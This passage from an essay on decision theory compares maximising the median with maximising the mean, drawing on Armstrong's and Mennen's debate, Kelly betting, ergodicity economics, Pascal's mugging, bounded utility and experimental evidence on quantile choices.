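Partly shared risks also prevent convergence, as with investments that all lose value in a recession. If each pair of deals has a correlation of 0.1, then however many deals the agent takes, the standard deviation of the average result never falls below about 0.155, which is more than the average gain of 0.1.

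A single large deal can outweigh all the others. Suppose an agent that maximises the median is offered a hundred ordinary deals and one that costs 300 and pays 1,000 with probability 0.4. The large deal would raise the mean by 100 but lower the median to about −290, so the agent refuses it, as it would without the other hundred.

Commenters on Armstrong's post also objected that some distributions have infinite variance, so the standard deviation gives no bound. Armstrong replied that the mean absolute deviation still gives one if the lottery has a mean. Averages can still converge when the variance is infinite, but more slowly. For one family of heavy-tailed distributions, averaging a hundred independent results reduces the spread to about 22 per cent of its original size, compared with 10 per cent when the variance is finite.

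The Cauchy distribution is a more extreme case. It looks like an ordinary bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and the average of any number of independent draws is exactly as spread out as one draw. It does have a median, at the centre of the curve. Armstrong saw this as an advantage of the median rule, since a mean maximiser can't evaluate such a lottery. But without a mean, there is also no best-mean policy for the median maximiser to converge to.

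### The seatbelt case

Armstrong tested his own proposal on the decision to wear a seatbelt, which people make thousands of times. Suppose wearing one takes trivial effort and prevents a one-in-a-million chance of death on each journey. Over 400,000 journeys, someone who never wears a seatbelt has about a 33 per cent chance of dying for lack of it. That is below one half, so a median maximiser never wears one, a result Armstrong called ridiculous.

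He replied that it comes from looking at seatbelts in isolation. People also have to decide whether to look before crossing a road, whether to smoke, and whether to walk along the edge of a tall building. Suppose a lifetime contains two million such choices, each with the same small risk and the same trivial precaution. The agent can skip only about 693,000 precautions before its chance of death reaches one half, so it takes the other 1.3 million. With twenty million choices, it takes about 97 per cent of the precautions.

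The agent comes to choose much as a cautious person would, but it still accepts a chance of death just below 50 per cent, as Armstrong admitted. The convergence result doesn't prevent this because the agent can die only once, so the losses from separate risks don't add up, and that single loss is far larger than the effort of all the precautions. If death is a billion times as bad as the effort of one precaution, the agent accepts an average loss equal to the effort of nearly 500 million precautions to save itself the effort of about 693,000. The standard deviation of the outcome is also about 500 million, so the bound permits such a loss.

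Armstrong's remedy was to consider milder harms as well. If the agent also wants to avoid light injuries, it will keep its total chance of any harm below one half. Light injuries are much more common than deaths, so he argued that this makes the chance of death very low. If one accident in a hundred is fatal and the same precautions prevent all accidents, the chance of death is indeed only about 0.7 per cent.

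Alex Mennen, a commenter, pointed out that a median maximiser does not prefer light injury to death if both fall in the bottom half of its outcomes. It is indifferent between a policy with a 49 per cent chance of death and an otherwise identical one with a 49 per cent chance of light injury. Planning to kill itself whenever it was injured would not lower its median. Mennen concluded that Armstrong's remedy works only if avoiding injury takes less effort, for each percentage point of risk, than avoiding death.

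The objection is stronger if different precautions prevent different harms. Suppose one kind prevents a one-in-a-million chance of death, another prevents a one-in-ten-thousand chance of light injury, and both take the same effort. An agent that wants to skip as many precautions as possible, while keeping its total chance of harm at or below one half, will skip the ones against death, because skipping each one adds only a hundredth as much to that total. Armstrong's reply depends on death being rare, but here that rarity makes the agent less careful to avoid it.

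Armstrong answered that adding more decisions would remove each problem Mennen raised. An outcome that can't affect the median when few decisions are combined may affect it when there are more. Mennen objected that this assumes the effects of different decisions simply add up, which they often don't. Armstrong denied that he needed the assumption, but did not prove a result without it. He also suggested that the agent should count decisions it can imagine facing as well as those it expects to face. That might bring it closer to maximising the mean, but it would no longer be maximising the median of its actual prospects.

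Mennen himself suggested a better argument for Armstrong's side. If the agent is very uncertain how well its life will go, a chance of death lowers the median value of its life even when that chance is far below one half. Suppose death is worth 0, and the value of a life without early death follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Chance of death | Median | Mean |
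|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 99.7 | 99 |
| 30% | 88.7 | 70 |
| 49% | 58.8 | 51 |
| 51% | 0 | 49 |

If an agent has a 49 per cent chance of death, almost all the futures in which it survives must be at least as good as the median, so the median is close to the worst of them. The agent therefore has a reason to reduce the risk of death long before that risk reaches 50 per cent.

Mennen still didn't find this convincing, and the table supports him. The first 1 per cent of risk lowers the median by only about 0.25, as if death were a loss of 25 rather than 100. That figure comes from the uncertainty about how well life will go, and would be the same if death were much worse. The median also drops from above 50 to 0 as the chance of death passes one half.

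### Background risk

Mennen's suggestion works much better for small gambles whose results are added to the agent's other gains and losses. Suppose those other gains and losses come to any amount between −10 and 10 with equal density, and don't depend on what the agent chooses. Their median is 0. If the agent takes one deal at 0.3, its total reaches a level t near 0 with probability

0.4 × (10.7 − t)/20 + 0.6 × (9.7 − t)/20 = (10.1 − t)/20.

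This equals one half when t is 0.1. A median maximiser that refused the deal when it faced no other risk now takes it and values it at exactly its mean. A win of 0.7 raises the chance of reaching the median and a loss of 0.3 lowers it, each in proportion to its size, so the agent weighs gains and losses as a mean maximiser does.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove more generally that if X has a higher mean than Y, there is some independent background risk Z such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. Any agent that respects dominance, not only a median maximiser, then has reason to choose X. For a finite set of gambles with different means and no extremely heavy tails, adding a single background risk can make each gamble dominate those with lower means. Pomatto and colleagues credit the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who was working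 on the question at the same time, with examples of two-outcome gambles that become ranked this way.

This works because X has the higher mean. Y's chance of falling short of a given amount of money, minus X's chance, may be positive for some amounts and negative for others. Added up over all amounts, these differences equal X's mean minus Y's mean, so their total is positive. Background risk replaces the difference at each amount with a weighted average of the differences at many amounts. If the risk is wide enough, the weights are nearly equal and the average is positive too.

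At very high and very low totals, an ordinary bell curve thins out so quickly that a few of the differences get nearly all the weight. Dominance therefore requires a background risk with heavier tails. For the median alone, a background risk with a wide and fairly flat middle is enough, as in the example.

The background risk needn't be enormous when the gamble is small. For an even chance of winning 12 dollars or losing 10, Pomatto and colleagues found a suitable background risk with a standard deviation of 3,525 dollars, drawn from a bell curve with 99 per cent probability. For an even chance of winning 100 dollars or losing 50, a standard deviation of 4,551 dollars was enough. They compare these risks to those of losing a job or of a change in house prices.

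This is good evidence that a median maximiser with an ordinary life would treat small independent gambles sensibly, even if it faced only one. The result doesn't help much with large gambles. With the same background of −10 to 10, the deal that costs 300 and pays 1,000 has a median of about −293. The result doesn't cover death either, because death ends the rest of life rather than adding an independent amount to how it turns out.

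Pomatto and colleagues also use their theorem to show that, for lotteries without extremely heavy tails, the mean is the only objective that meets three conditions. It values a sure 1 at 1, never values a dominated lottery more highly than the one that dominates it, and values two independent lotteries together at the sum of their separate values. The median breaks the last condition, since one deal at a price of 0.3 has a median of −0.3, but two together have a median of 0.4 rather than −0.6. Large background risks can make a median maximiser satisfy this condition approximately, but no amount of combining makes the median and the mean identical.

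### When gains compound

All these results apply to gains that are added together. When an investor reinvests each year's profits, the gains compound instead, and the total no longer settles near its mean.

Suppose an agent starts with a wealth of 1 and can bet on a coin that it calls correctly with probability 0.6. Each round it stakes a fraction f of its wealth and either wins or loses that stake. After 100 rounds with 60 wins, its wealth is (1 + f)⁶⁰(1 − f)⁴⁰. More wins always mean more wealth, and the median number of wins is 60, so that amount is also its median wealth. Its mean wealth after 100 rounds is (1 + 0.2f)¹⁰⁰.

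| Fraction staked each round | Median wealth | Mean wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 83 million |

The mean keeps rising with the stake, while the median peaks at a stake of 0.2. An agent that stakes everything loses all its money unless it wins a hundred times in a row, which has a probability of less than one in a sextillion. Its mean is so high because it would have 2¹⁰⁰ in that one case.

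To find out what the median maximiser is approximately maximising, we take logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log wealth after 100 rounds is the sum of 100 independent gains and losses, and its median is close to its mean. The median of wealth is also just the median of log wealth converted back, because the median keeps its place under any increasing rescaling. A policy with a high expected log wealth therefore has a high median wealth. The expected change in log wealth per round is

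0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.2.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed this way of setting stakes in 1956. For even-money bets won with probability p, the *Kelly rule* is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of one's wealth. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman showed that, in the long run, the policy with the highest expected log wealth reaches a large target in the least expected time and leads to the largest fortune after a fixed number of rounds.

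Ethier showed in 1988 that the Kelly rule also maximises the gambler's median wealth in the limit of many rounds. In *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune* (2004), he extended the result and argued that a high median is a desirable feature of the rule. The fixed stake with the best median still depends on the number of rounds. With one round, the agent will probably win, so the best fixed stake is everything it has. With two rounds, the median number of wins is 1, and the best fixed stake is 0.

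The Kelly rule can have the best median only among a limited class of policies, such as those that stake the same fraction every round. An agent free to vary its stakes can do better. In a game with three rounds, it can proceed as follows:

1. Stake everything. With probability 0.6, it now has 2.
2. Stake 2/3. After a win it has 2⅔ and stops.
3. After a loss in the second round it has 1⅓, and stakes all of it for another chance to reach 2⅔.

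The agent that varies its stakes reaches 2⅔ with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.504, so its median is 2⅔, compared with about 1.19 for the best fixed stake. But it ends up with nothing in the other 49.6 per cent of cases, much like the agent that skips its seatbelt.

In the game with 100 rounds, the same approach gives a median of about 44 instead of 7.5, again with almost an even chance of losing everything. As the game gets longer, the growth rates of the two medians converge to about 2 per cent per round, but two policies with the same long-run growth rate can carry very different risks of ruin.

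### Samuelson's objection to the Kelly rule

Some of the Kelly rule's supporters concluded that anyone investing for long enough should follow it, whatever their attitude to risk. Samuelson (1971) rejected this conclusion in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*. (The geometric mean is the average on the log scale, converted back to money.) In a later paper, reprinted in 2011 as *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he conceded that someone who maximises mean log wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one". But he argued that a strategy can be very likely to come out ahead without having higher expected utility.

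The coin game shows that he was right. An agent that maximises the expected square root of wealth stakes about 38 per cent each round, while one whose utility is −1 divided by wealth stakes about 10 per cent. These fractions are the same for one round as for a thousand, so neither agent moves towards Kelly's 20 per cent. When gains add up, many different objectives eventually lead to the same choices, but when gains compound, expected-utility maximisers with different utility functions can keep choosing differently however many rounds they play. The choice of a median maximiser who stakes a fixed fraction does approach that of the expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility.

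The finance professor William Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing*, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct but defends the Kelly rule for many practical uses. He reports a simulation in which an investor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each of which returns 14 per cent more than the stake on average. He ran it 1,000 times with full Kelly stakes and 1,000 times with half Kelly stakes.

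| Result | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Mean | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Runs ending above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs ending above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Even after 700 favourable bets, the mean under the full Kelly rule is nearly three times the median. One run lost more than 98 per cent of the starting money. An investor who mainly wants to avoid a loss has good reason to prefer half Kelly, even though its median and mean are lower.

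### Ergodicity economics

The difference between adding and compounding is the starting point of *ergodicity economics*, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over a long time for one person equals its average over many people at one moment. For example, suppose a fair coin multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Averaged over many people, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one person who keeps playing will get about as many heads as tails, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies their wealth by 0.9. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, and median wealth is about half a per cent of it.

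Peters (2019) argues in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that expected utility theory makes "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". On his approach, an agent should maximise the growth of its wealth over time. This means maximising expected log wealth if gains compound, and the mean if they add up.

According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, economists have replied that expected utility theory makes no such assumption. The reply seems right, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't depend on repeated bets, as Vaniver pointed out to Houshalter. The economics researcher Matt Ford similarly complains that work on ergodicity economics often presents expected utility as suitable only for static problems. A hundred rounds of compounding bets are also one lottery over final wealth, which an expected-utility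 maximiser can rank like any other.

Ford and John Kay also argued that the approach works only where no measurable uncertainty is left. Eleven defenders answered in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* that this argument rests on a misunderstanding, and Ford and Kay maintained in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism stands. The criticism has some merit for finite games. In an endless run of the game with a 0.6 chance of winning, an agent that stakes 20 per cent of its wealth each round is certain to have a growth rate of about 2 per cent per round. After 100 rounds, however, it still has an 18 per cent chance of having less than it started with, and it cannot weigh that risk using the long-run rate.

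The LessWrong post that urges readers to give up the independence axiom uses an agent that follows ergodicity economics as its main example. According to the post, this agent's utility function changes with its circumstances. It is logarithmic when gains compound and linear when they add up. Adding a common component to two gambles may therefore reverse the agent's preference between them if it turns an additive process into a compounding one.

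One commenter replied that only the agent's policy changes, while its preferences over final wealth stay the same. For example, an agent that maximises expected log wealth accepts a fair coin flip that wins 50 or loses 40 if its wealth is above 200, and refuses it below 200. With a large fortune and many small bets, it therefore behaves almost like a mean maximiser, though its utility function hasn't changed. It satisfies independence because it maximises expected utility.

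The author answered that the two agents still differ over large additive bets. Suppose the agent has 100. If we describe a coin flip as adding 50 or subtracting 40, ergodicity economics uses the mean, so the agent should accept. If we describe the same flip as multiplying wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, the agent should refuse. The logarithmic agent refuses in both cases. The commenter thought refusing was better for someone who wants their wealth to grow, since a loss would take 40 per cent of it.

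The example supports the author's claim that ergodicity economics isn't the same as logarithmic utility, but it doesn't show that the approach violates independence. Under both descriptions the agent ends up with 150 or 60 with equal probability, so the lottery over final wealth is the same. If a rule has the agent accept this lottery under one description and refuse it under the other, the rule doesn't rank lotteries over final wealth, and independence is a condition on such rankings. Another commenter said the approach violates completeness instead, because it has no single scale for comparing an additive gamble with a compounding one.

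If we settle in advance whether gains add or multiply, the agent maximises the expectation of one fixed function, wealth if they add or its logarithm if they multiply, and so satisfies independence. Otherwise, the function depends on how gains combine in each problem, much as the median maximiser's step utility depends on the available options.

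## What speaks for and against the best-median policy?

The strongest point in favour of the best-median policy is that an agent that chooses it ignores tiny chances of vast rewards. But the agent also ignores tiny chances of disaster, and sometimes even a 49 per cent chance. The median and the mean recommend much the same thing when many small independent gambles add up, so the case for either has to rest mainly on rare or extreme gambles.

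### Pascal's mugging

In Russell's (2022) version of the thought experiment, from *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal assigns 1 unit of utility to each extra day and 1 unit to his wallet. He thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger will keep his word.

| Choice | Result | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Lose 1, with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of also gaining 10¹⁸ | −1 | 99 |
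| Refuse | 0 for certain | 0 | 0 |

Pascal maximises the mean, so he pays the mugger. Whatever probability p Pascal names, the mugger can promise more than 1/p days. A median maximiser refuses, and would still refuse if the mugger promised more.

In Russell's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in judging tiny probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell which are which. Each mugger promises enough to make the offer worth 1.5 units by Pascal's own estimate. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is actually worth only about 0.75, because the average chance of honesty is about half his guess, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500. So he should plan to give his wallet only to the muggers who seem less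 honest. Allowing for errors changes how much a mugger has to promise, but a large enough promise still justifies handing over the wallet.

Armstrong notes in *Median utility rather than mean?* that a median maximiser would pay too if it met enough independent muggers, and considers this the right behaviour. Here it would need to meet about 7 × 10¹⁵ before the chance that at least one was honest reached one half. Mennen replied that paying them all isn't an available policy, because nobody could afford it.

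In the mugging, an agent that refuses almost always ends up better off than one that pays. In general, though, the median rule guarantees only that the agent will reach the highest available median at least half the time. A defender of the rule generalised too far from the mugging in the comments, claiming that the rule gives better outcomes at least half the time. Suppose one lottery pays 10 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0, and another, independent of it, pays 11 with probability 0.49 and otherwise 9. The first has the higher median, 10 against 9, but the second pays more in 74 per cent of cases.

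### Gambles with no finite mean

The St Petersburg game, whose prizes double as their probabilities halve, has an infinite mean. Doubling every prize makes the game plainly better, but the mean is still infinite, so comparing means doesn't show the improvement. Comparing medians does, because the median rises from 2 dollars to 4 dollars. Paying 100 dollars for a one-in-a-million chance to play also has an infinite mean, but its median is a loss of 100 dollars.

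Cramer and Bernoulli's remedy, averaging the square root or the logarithm of wealth, works only for the original prizes. For any utility function with no upper limit, we can choose prizes whose utilities are at least 1, 2, 4 and so on, which makes expected utility infinite again.

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a finite universe can't contain such a game, and that any finite version has a finite mean. That still leaves a disagreement about price. If the original game stops after 40 tosses, its mean is 20 dollars, so a mean maximiser would pay nearly that much for a game that pays more than 20 dollars only one time in 32. The commenter answered that logarithmic utility already gives a sensible price by taking the size of the prizes into account.

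The Cauchy distribution, the heavy-tailed curve from the last section, has no mean because the average depends on the limits used to calculate it, and no choice of limits is more correct than the others. If the distribution is centred on 0 with a spread of 1, the probability-weighted outcomes between −L and L add up to 0. As L grows, the total between −L and 2L approaches 0.22, and the total between −L and 1,000L approaches 2.2.

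The median is easy to find. If the curve is centred on c with spread s, the chance of getting at least x is

1/2 − arctan((x − c)/s)/π,

which is exactly one half when x = c. A median maximiser therefore prefers a Cauchy lottery centred on 3 to one centred on 2.

This advantage is smaller than it looks. If the two lotteries have the same spread, the one centred on 3 stochastically dominates the other, so we can rank them without medians. The doubled St Petersburg game also dominates the original. The median rule ranks two Cauchy lotteries with the same centre equally, even if one has a spread a million times greater. Rostek advises against maximising quantiles in problems where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

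### When outcomes have only an order

Letter grades are one of Rostek's examples of outcomes with an order but no natural scale. Suppose a student can choose between an exam and coursework. The last two columns give the mean under two ways of assigning numbers to the grades A, B, C and D, both of which keep the grades in order.

| Option | Possible grades | Median | Mean with 4, 3, 2, 1 | Mean with 10, 9, 8, 0 |
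|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | A with probability 0.3, B with 0.3, D with 0.4 | B | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Coursework | B with probability 0.1, C with 0.9 | C | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Which option has the higher mean depends on how much worse a D is than a C, but the exam has the higher median either way. Rostek suggests that this can make the median useful to someone who has to recommend an option to many people who agree only on the order of the outcomes. It can also help a person who doesn't trust her own sense of how much better one outcome is than another. But if the student would lose her scholarship by getting a D, she does know something about how much worse a D is, and a median maximiser would ignore it.

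### The worse half of cases

A median maximiser would pay nothing for fire insurance. Suppose an agent's only wealth is a house worth 300,000, which has a 1 per cent chance of burning down, and full insurance costs 100. Without insurance, the agent's median wealth is 300,000 and the mean is 297,000. With it, both are 299,900. By refusing the insurance, the agent gives up a gain of 2,900 in the mean to save 100 in the median.

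Mennen raised this example against Armstrong, who replied that the agent should consider all its financial decisions together. That would help if the agent's other wealth varied widely and independently of the fire, because a fire would then move some probability from above the median to below it, as with the background risks in the last section. It doesn't help if a fire leaves the agent in the worse half of its possible futures whether or not the insurer pays.

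The agent is also indifferent to anything it could do after an accident to prevent further harm. Suppose an accident happens with probability 0.2, and the agent can plan either to get treatment afterwards or to go without. Higher numbers are better.

| Policy | No accident (0.8) | Accident (0.2) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get treatment | 100 | 60 | 100 | 92 |
| Go without | 100 | 10 | 100 | 82 |

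The median maximiser is indifferent between getting treatment and going without, even though getting treatment stochastically dominates. It gives the same chance of reaching 100 and a higher chance of reaching any level above 10 and up to 60.

A naive median maximiser that reconsidered after the accident would get treatment, because it would then compare 60 with 10. An agent that ranks whole policies from the start is indifferent, and ranking policies this way is also how it avoids money pumps. Anyone who defends the median rule by appealing to policies must therefore accept that harm in the worse half of cases doesn't count.

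One commenter on Armstrong's post, an electrical engineer, described a more cautious use of typical values. The engineer first assumes that every part behaves exactly as rated, which shows what the circuit will probably do. If deviations might matter, the engineer then checks the worst combination of the largest possible deviations, a step that a median maximiser would skip.

### Breaking ties

A tie-breaking rule can make the agent in the table get treatment. The rule could discard any policy that another policy dominates, although several policies may remain. It could compare means, but this requires a numerical scale and fails when there is no mean. It could also compare a second quantile, which needs only an order, but someone has to choose which one. The lower quartile, at level 0.25, does not break the tie, because the chance of an accident is only 0.2 and the quartile is therefore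 100 under both policies. The quantile at level 0.1 favours treatment, since it is 60 with treatment and 10 without.

Tie-breaking helps only when the medians are exactly equal. Suppose treatment is possible only if the agent has already bought a first-aid kit for 1. Buying the kit gives 99 without an accident and 59 with one, so the median falls from 100 to 99. The agent therefore refuses to pay 1 for a 20 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 49.

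Any such rule gives the median absolute priority. The best-median policy will then avoid pointless waste, but the agent still won't accept even a slightly lower median to prevent a disaster in the worse half of outcomes.

### The mugger and the seatbelt

Mennen's most serious objection was that a median maximiser refuses Pascal's mugger for the wrong reason. Considered in isolation, wearing a seatbelt on one journey affects the medians in the same way as paying the mugger. Each option almost certainly brings a small loss and has a very small chance of making an enormous difference. In both problems, the median is −1 if the agent accepts the small loss and 0 if it doesn't.

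We can compare the two problems by giving the effort of wearing a seatbelt the same value as Pascal's wallet, 1 unit. As before, the belt prevents a one-in-a-million chance of death, and death is a billion times as bad as the effort.

| What the agent maximises | Pays the mugger? | Wears the seatbelt? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | No | No |
| Mean, with no limit on utility | Yes, for a mean gain of 99 | Yes, for a mean gain of 999 |
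| Mean, with gains and losses capped at 10¹² | No, since the promise is worth only 0.0001 | Yes, for a mean gain of 999 |

Only the capped version gives the answers most people want in both problems. It accounts for how much is at stake and how likely it is, but no promise can be worth more than the cap.

Mennen pointed out that a procedure choosing at random would refuse the mugger about half the time, so refusing is weak evidence that a decision rule is good. A rule adjusted until it gives the right answers to a few known puzzles is likely to fail on problems nobody has thought of. Armstrong replied that the rule performs better once the agent faces many decisions together. But this doesn't answer the objection, because the agent still refuses the mugger for the same reason.

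A defender of the rule doubted that skipping a seatbelt just once would be a mistake, since it would almost always turn out better. Mennen replied with the example of a button that kills the agent with probability 0.49 and otherwise pays 5 dollars. If the agent will never face another decision to combine with this one, a median maximiser presses the button, which seems clearly wrong.

### Bounded utility

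A bounded utility function keeps the utility of every outcome between two fixed limits. An agent with such a function still maximises expected utility, so it satisfies independence. Its expected utility is also finite for every lottery, including the St Petersburg and Cauchy lotteries.

Houshalter wants an agent to ignore improbable rewards, but objects in *Against Expected Utility* that a bound on utility makes it indifferent to large rewards even when they are likely. In his example, utility levels off at around 1,000 lives, so saving 2,000 lives is only 0.001 per cent better than saving 1,000. The agent would therefore rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000.

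Mennen replied that Houshalter had set the bound too low. We can check this with a utility of n/(n + K) for saving n lives, which approaches 1 as n grows. As long as n is below 49K, an agent with this utility function accepts a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of doubling the number saved and a 1 per cent chance of saving nobody. If K is 1,000, it starts refusing at 49,000 lives. If K is ten billion, it accepts until n reaches 490 billion, far more people than are alive today.

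The higher bound still protects the agent from the mugger. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of saving any number of people has an expected utility below 10⁻¹⁶, while saving one person for certain has a utility of about 10⁻¹⁰, so the agent won't give up one life for the mugger's promise, however large it is. It would do so only if K were above about 10¹⁶ and the promise were large enough.

Mennen also argued that refusing to double is right when the numbers are large enough. He asked whether Houshalter would prefer the certainty of an unimaginably large, happy civilisation or a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of a vastly larger one and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Houshalter leaned towards the gamble but wasn't sure. They disagree about what is valuable, which can't be resolved by mathematical argument.

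Someone has to choose K and the shape of the curve. Mennen denied that this choice is arbitrary, because the bound describes preferences people already have. To test for a bound, he takes an ordinary preference and asks whether any outcome, at a given absurdly small probability, would be good or bad enough to outweigh it. If none would, the person's utility is bounded, and refusing the mugger is evidence of this. Armstrong thought that someone who starts with an unbounded measure and caps it to avoid muggers has already violated independence by choosing the cap. Mennen's answer is better if the person never had unbounded preferences, but it offers little to someone who sincerely values every life equally, without limit.

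Another commenter proposed keeping the utility function unchanged and assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. If the probability of receiving n days falls at least as fast as 1/n, the expected value of a promise stays below a fixed amount. Houshalter objected that an agent with such probabilities could hardly ever accept a well-supported theory that implied enormous stakes.

### Compromises between the median and the mean

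Armstrong (2015), in *Mean of quantiles*, proposed averaging the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. The general version divides the probability into n equal parts and averages the n − 1 values at the boundaries. A commenter, gjm, proved that this average approaches the mean, if there is one, as n grows. This happens because closely spaced quantiles represent equal shares of the probability. For a Cauchy lottery, the quantiles above the centre cancel those below it, so the average is the centre for every n. For the St Petersburg game, the average is 2.3 when n is 4, 6 when n is 1,024, and about 10 when n is a million.

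Houshalter had suggested averaging n draws from a lottery, then taking the median of all possible averages. With one draw this is the lottery's median, and as n grows it approaches the mean, if there is one. It is also the median result per lottery for someone who faces n independent copies, so the method treats every isolated decision as a repeated one. Houshalter later said that Armstrong's proposal was much better.

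Neither compromise satisfies independence. To show this, suppose lottery A gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while lottery B gives a sure 5. If we mix each with a sure 0, keeping a weight of 1/3 on the original lottery, A becomes a 0.2 chance of 10 and B becomes a 1/3 chance of 5.

| Objective | A | B | A mixed with 0 | B mixed with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three quartiles | 6.67 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
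| Median of the average of three draws | 6.67 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

Both objectives rank A above B but rank the mixture containing B above the mixture containing A. With a suitable third lottery, the usual median also reverses its ranking at this weight. The compromises don't remove these reversals, and a larger n only moves them to smaller probabilities.

The same is true of indifference to disaster. With n equal parts, a harm whose probability is 1/n or less has no effect on the mean of quantiles, so an agent needs more than 100 parts before a 1 per cent chance of fire affects its score. An agent that uses 10¹⁶ parts pays Russell's mugger, and Armstrong acknowledged that his proposal has this result when n is large enough.

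| Remedy | Does independence survive? | What someone has to choose | What has no effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Yes | The bound and the shape of the curve | No possible outcome, if utility is strictly increasing |
| Mean of quantiles | No | n and a numerical scale | A prize with probability below 1/n, or a harm with probability up to 1/n |
| Median of sample means | No | n and a numerical scale | A rare prize or harm with probability below about 0.69/n |

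Both compromises also average outcomes, so unlike the median they need more than a ranking. A commenter called Lumifer asked Armstrong what standard would make one compromise better than another. Houshalter answered that there is no objective standard, and that the aim is to match what people actually want. This seems a weak basis for choosing n. The statistician John Tukey's *trimean* gives the median twice the weight of each quartile. Gjm guessed that the trimean would be better for most purposes, but agreed that this depends on the purpose.

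### One life or a chance of a thousand

Houshalter objected to expected utility because he thought averaging makes sense only over many bets. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Joe Carlsmith defends expected utility for a single choice between saving one life for certain and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. A median maximiser saves the one life, since the median number of lives saved by the gamble is 0. Carlsmith would take the gamble, though it would probably save nobody, and he gives three arguments for doing so.

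One argument breaks the small probability into larger ones. Suppose you are indifferent between saving any number of people for certain and a coin toss that saves twice as many or nobody. Starting from one person, seven tosses in a row give about a 0.8 per cent chance of saving 128 people, which should then be as good as saving one for certain. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 is better still. A median maximiser won't accept this reasoning. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.51, a median maximiser prefers each toss to the sure result it would replace, but prefers saving one person for certain to all seven tosses together. This is the conflict between steps and plans that we saw with A and B, so a resolute median maximiser already has a reply, but it requires rejecting separability.

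Carlsmith's second argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. The risky option saves 1,000 people if ball 1 comes out. It shouldn't matter whether we save a given person on ball 1 or on ball 2, since the two are equally likely. So we can move people from ball 1 to other balls, one at a time, until we save ten people whichever ball comes out, which is better than saving one.

To resist this, a median maximiser has to say that moving someone can matter even though nobody's chance of survival changes. If we move one person to each new ball, the median number saved stays at 0 until 50 balls save someone, then rises to 1. Everyone, including the person moved to the fiftieth ball, still has a 1 per cent chance of survival. This argument seems the harder one for a median maximiser to answer, because it needs neither repeated bets nor a sequence of choices. But it assumes that the value of saving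 one person doesn't depend on how many others survive.

Finally, Carlsmith asks what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option saves one at random, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of survival. The risky option gives each a 1 per cent chance, so everyone should prefer it. But a drowning median maximiser would be indifferent, because both chances are too small to change the median result, which is death.

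Carlsmith notes that, with unbounded utility, the coin-toss argument also leads an agent to give up any good outcome for a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one. He calls this a red flag and one reason for his interest in bounded utility. A commenter suggested that in a real emergency people may prefer the certain rescue because they doubt that the chance of saving 1,000 is really 1 per cent. That would be a reason to question the probability, but not to maximise the median.

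### Do people maximise quantiles?

Some professions already use quantiles. Oil and gas executives, for example, look at the production levels that a well will exceed with probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent. *Do people maximize quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on whether ordinary people choose this way. It concludes that a quantile model did better than expected utility for 32 to 55 per cent of participants, depending on the measure.

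Their working paper, de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020), gives a range of 30 to 50 per cent. It reports on 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, who each made 242 choices between two lotteries. One lottery paid 6 or 10 dollars. The other paid 2 or 16 dollars in half the choices, and 2 or 24 dollars in the rest. The probabilities varied in steps of 0.1. Raising the top prize from 16 to 24 dollars should not change the choices of someone who maximises a fixed quantile, because the order of the four prizes stays the same.

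The researchers fitted two models to each person's choices. In one, the person maximises a quantile. In the other, the person maximises expected utility, with utility equal to money raised to some power. The quantile model correctly predicted more choices for 19 to 25 people, and the expected-utility model for 35 to 40, depending on the cut-off used for predictions. The average estimated quantile was 0.42, a little below the median, and about 80 per cent of people had estimates between 0.3 and 0.6.

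In the second part, participants chose one of six rules for a computer to follow on their behalf, once for each of eight sets of prizes. Three rules maximised the average of the money, of its square root or of its square. The other three maximised the amount that a person had at least a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of earning. The most popular rules were the ones that maximised the average money and the median (the 50 per cent rule).

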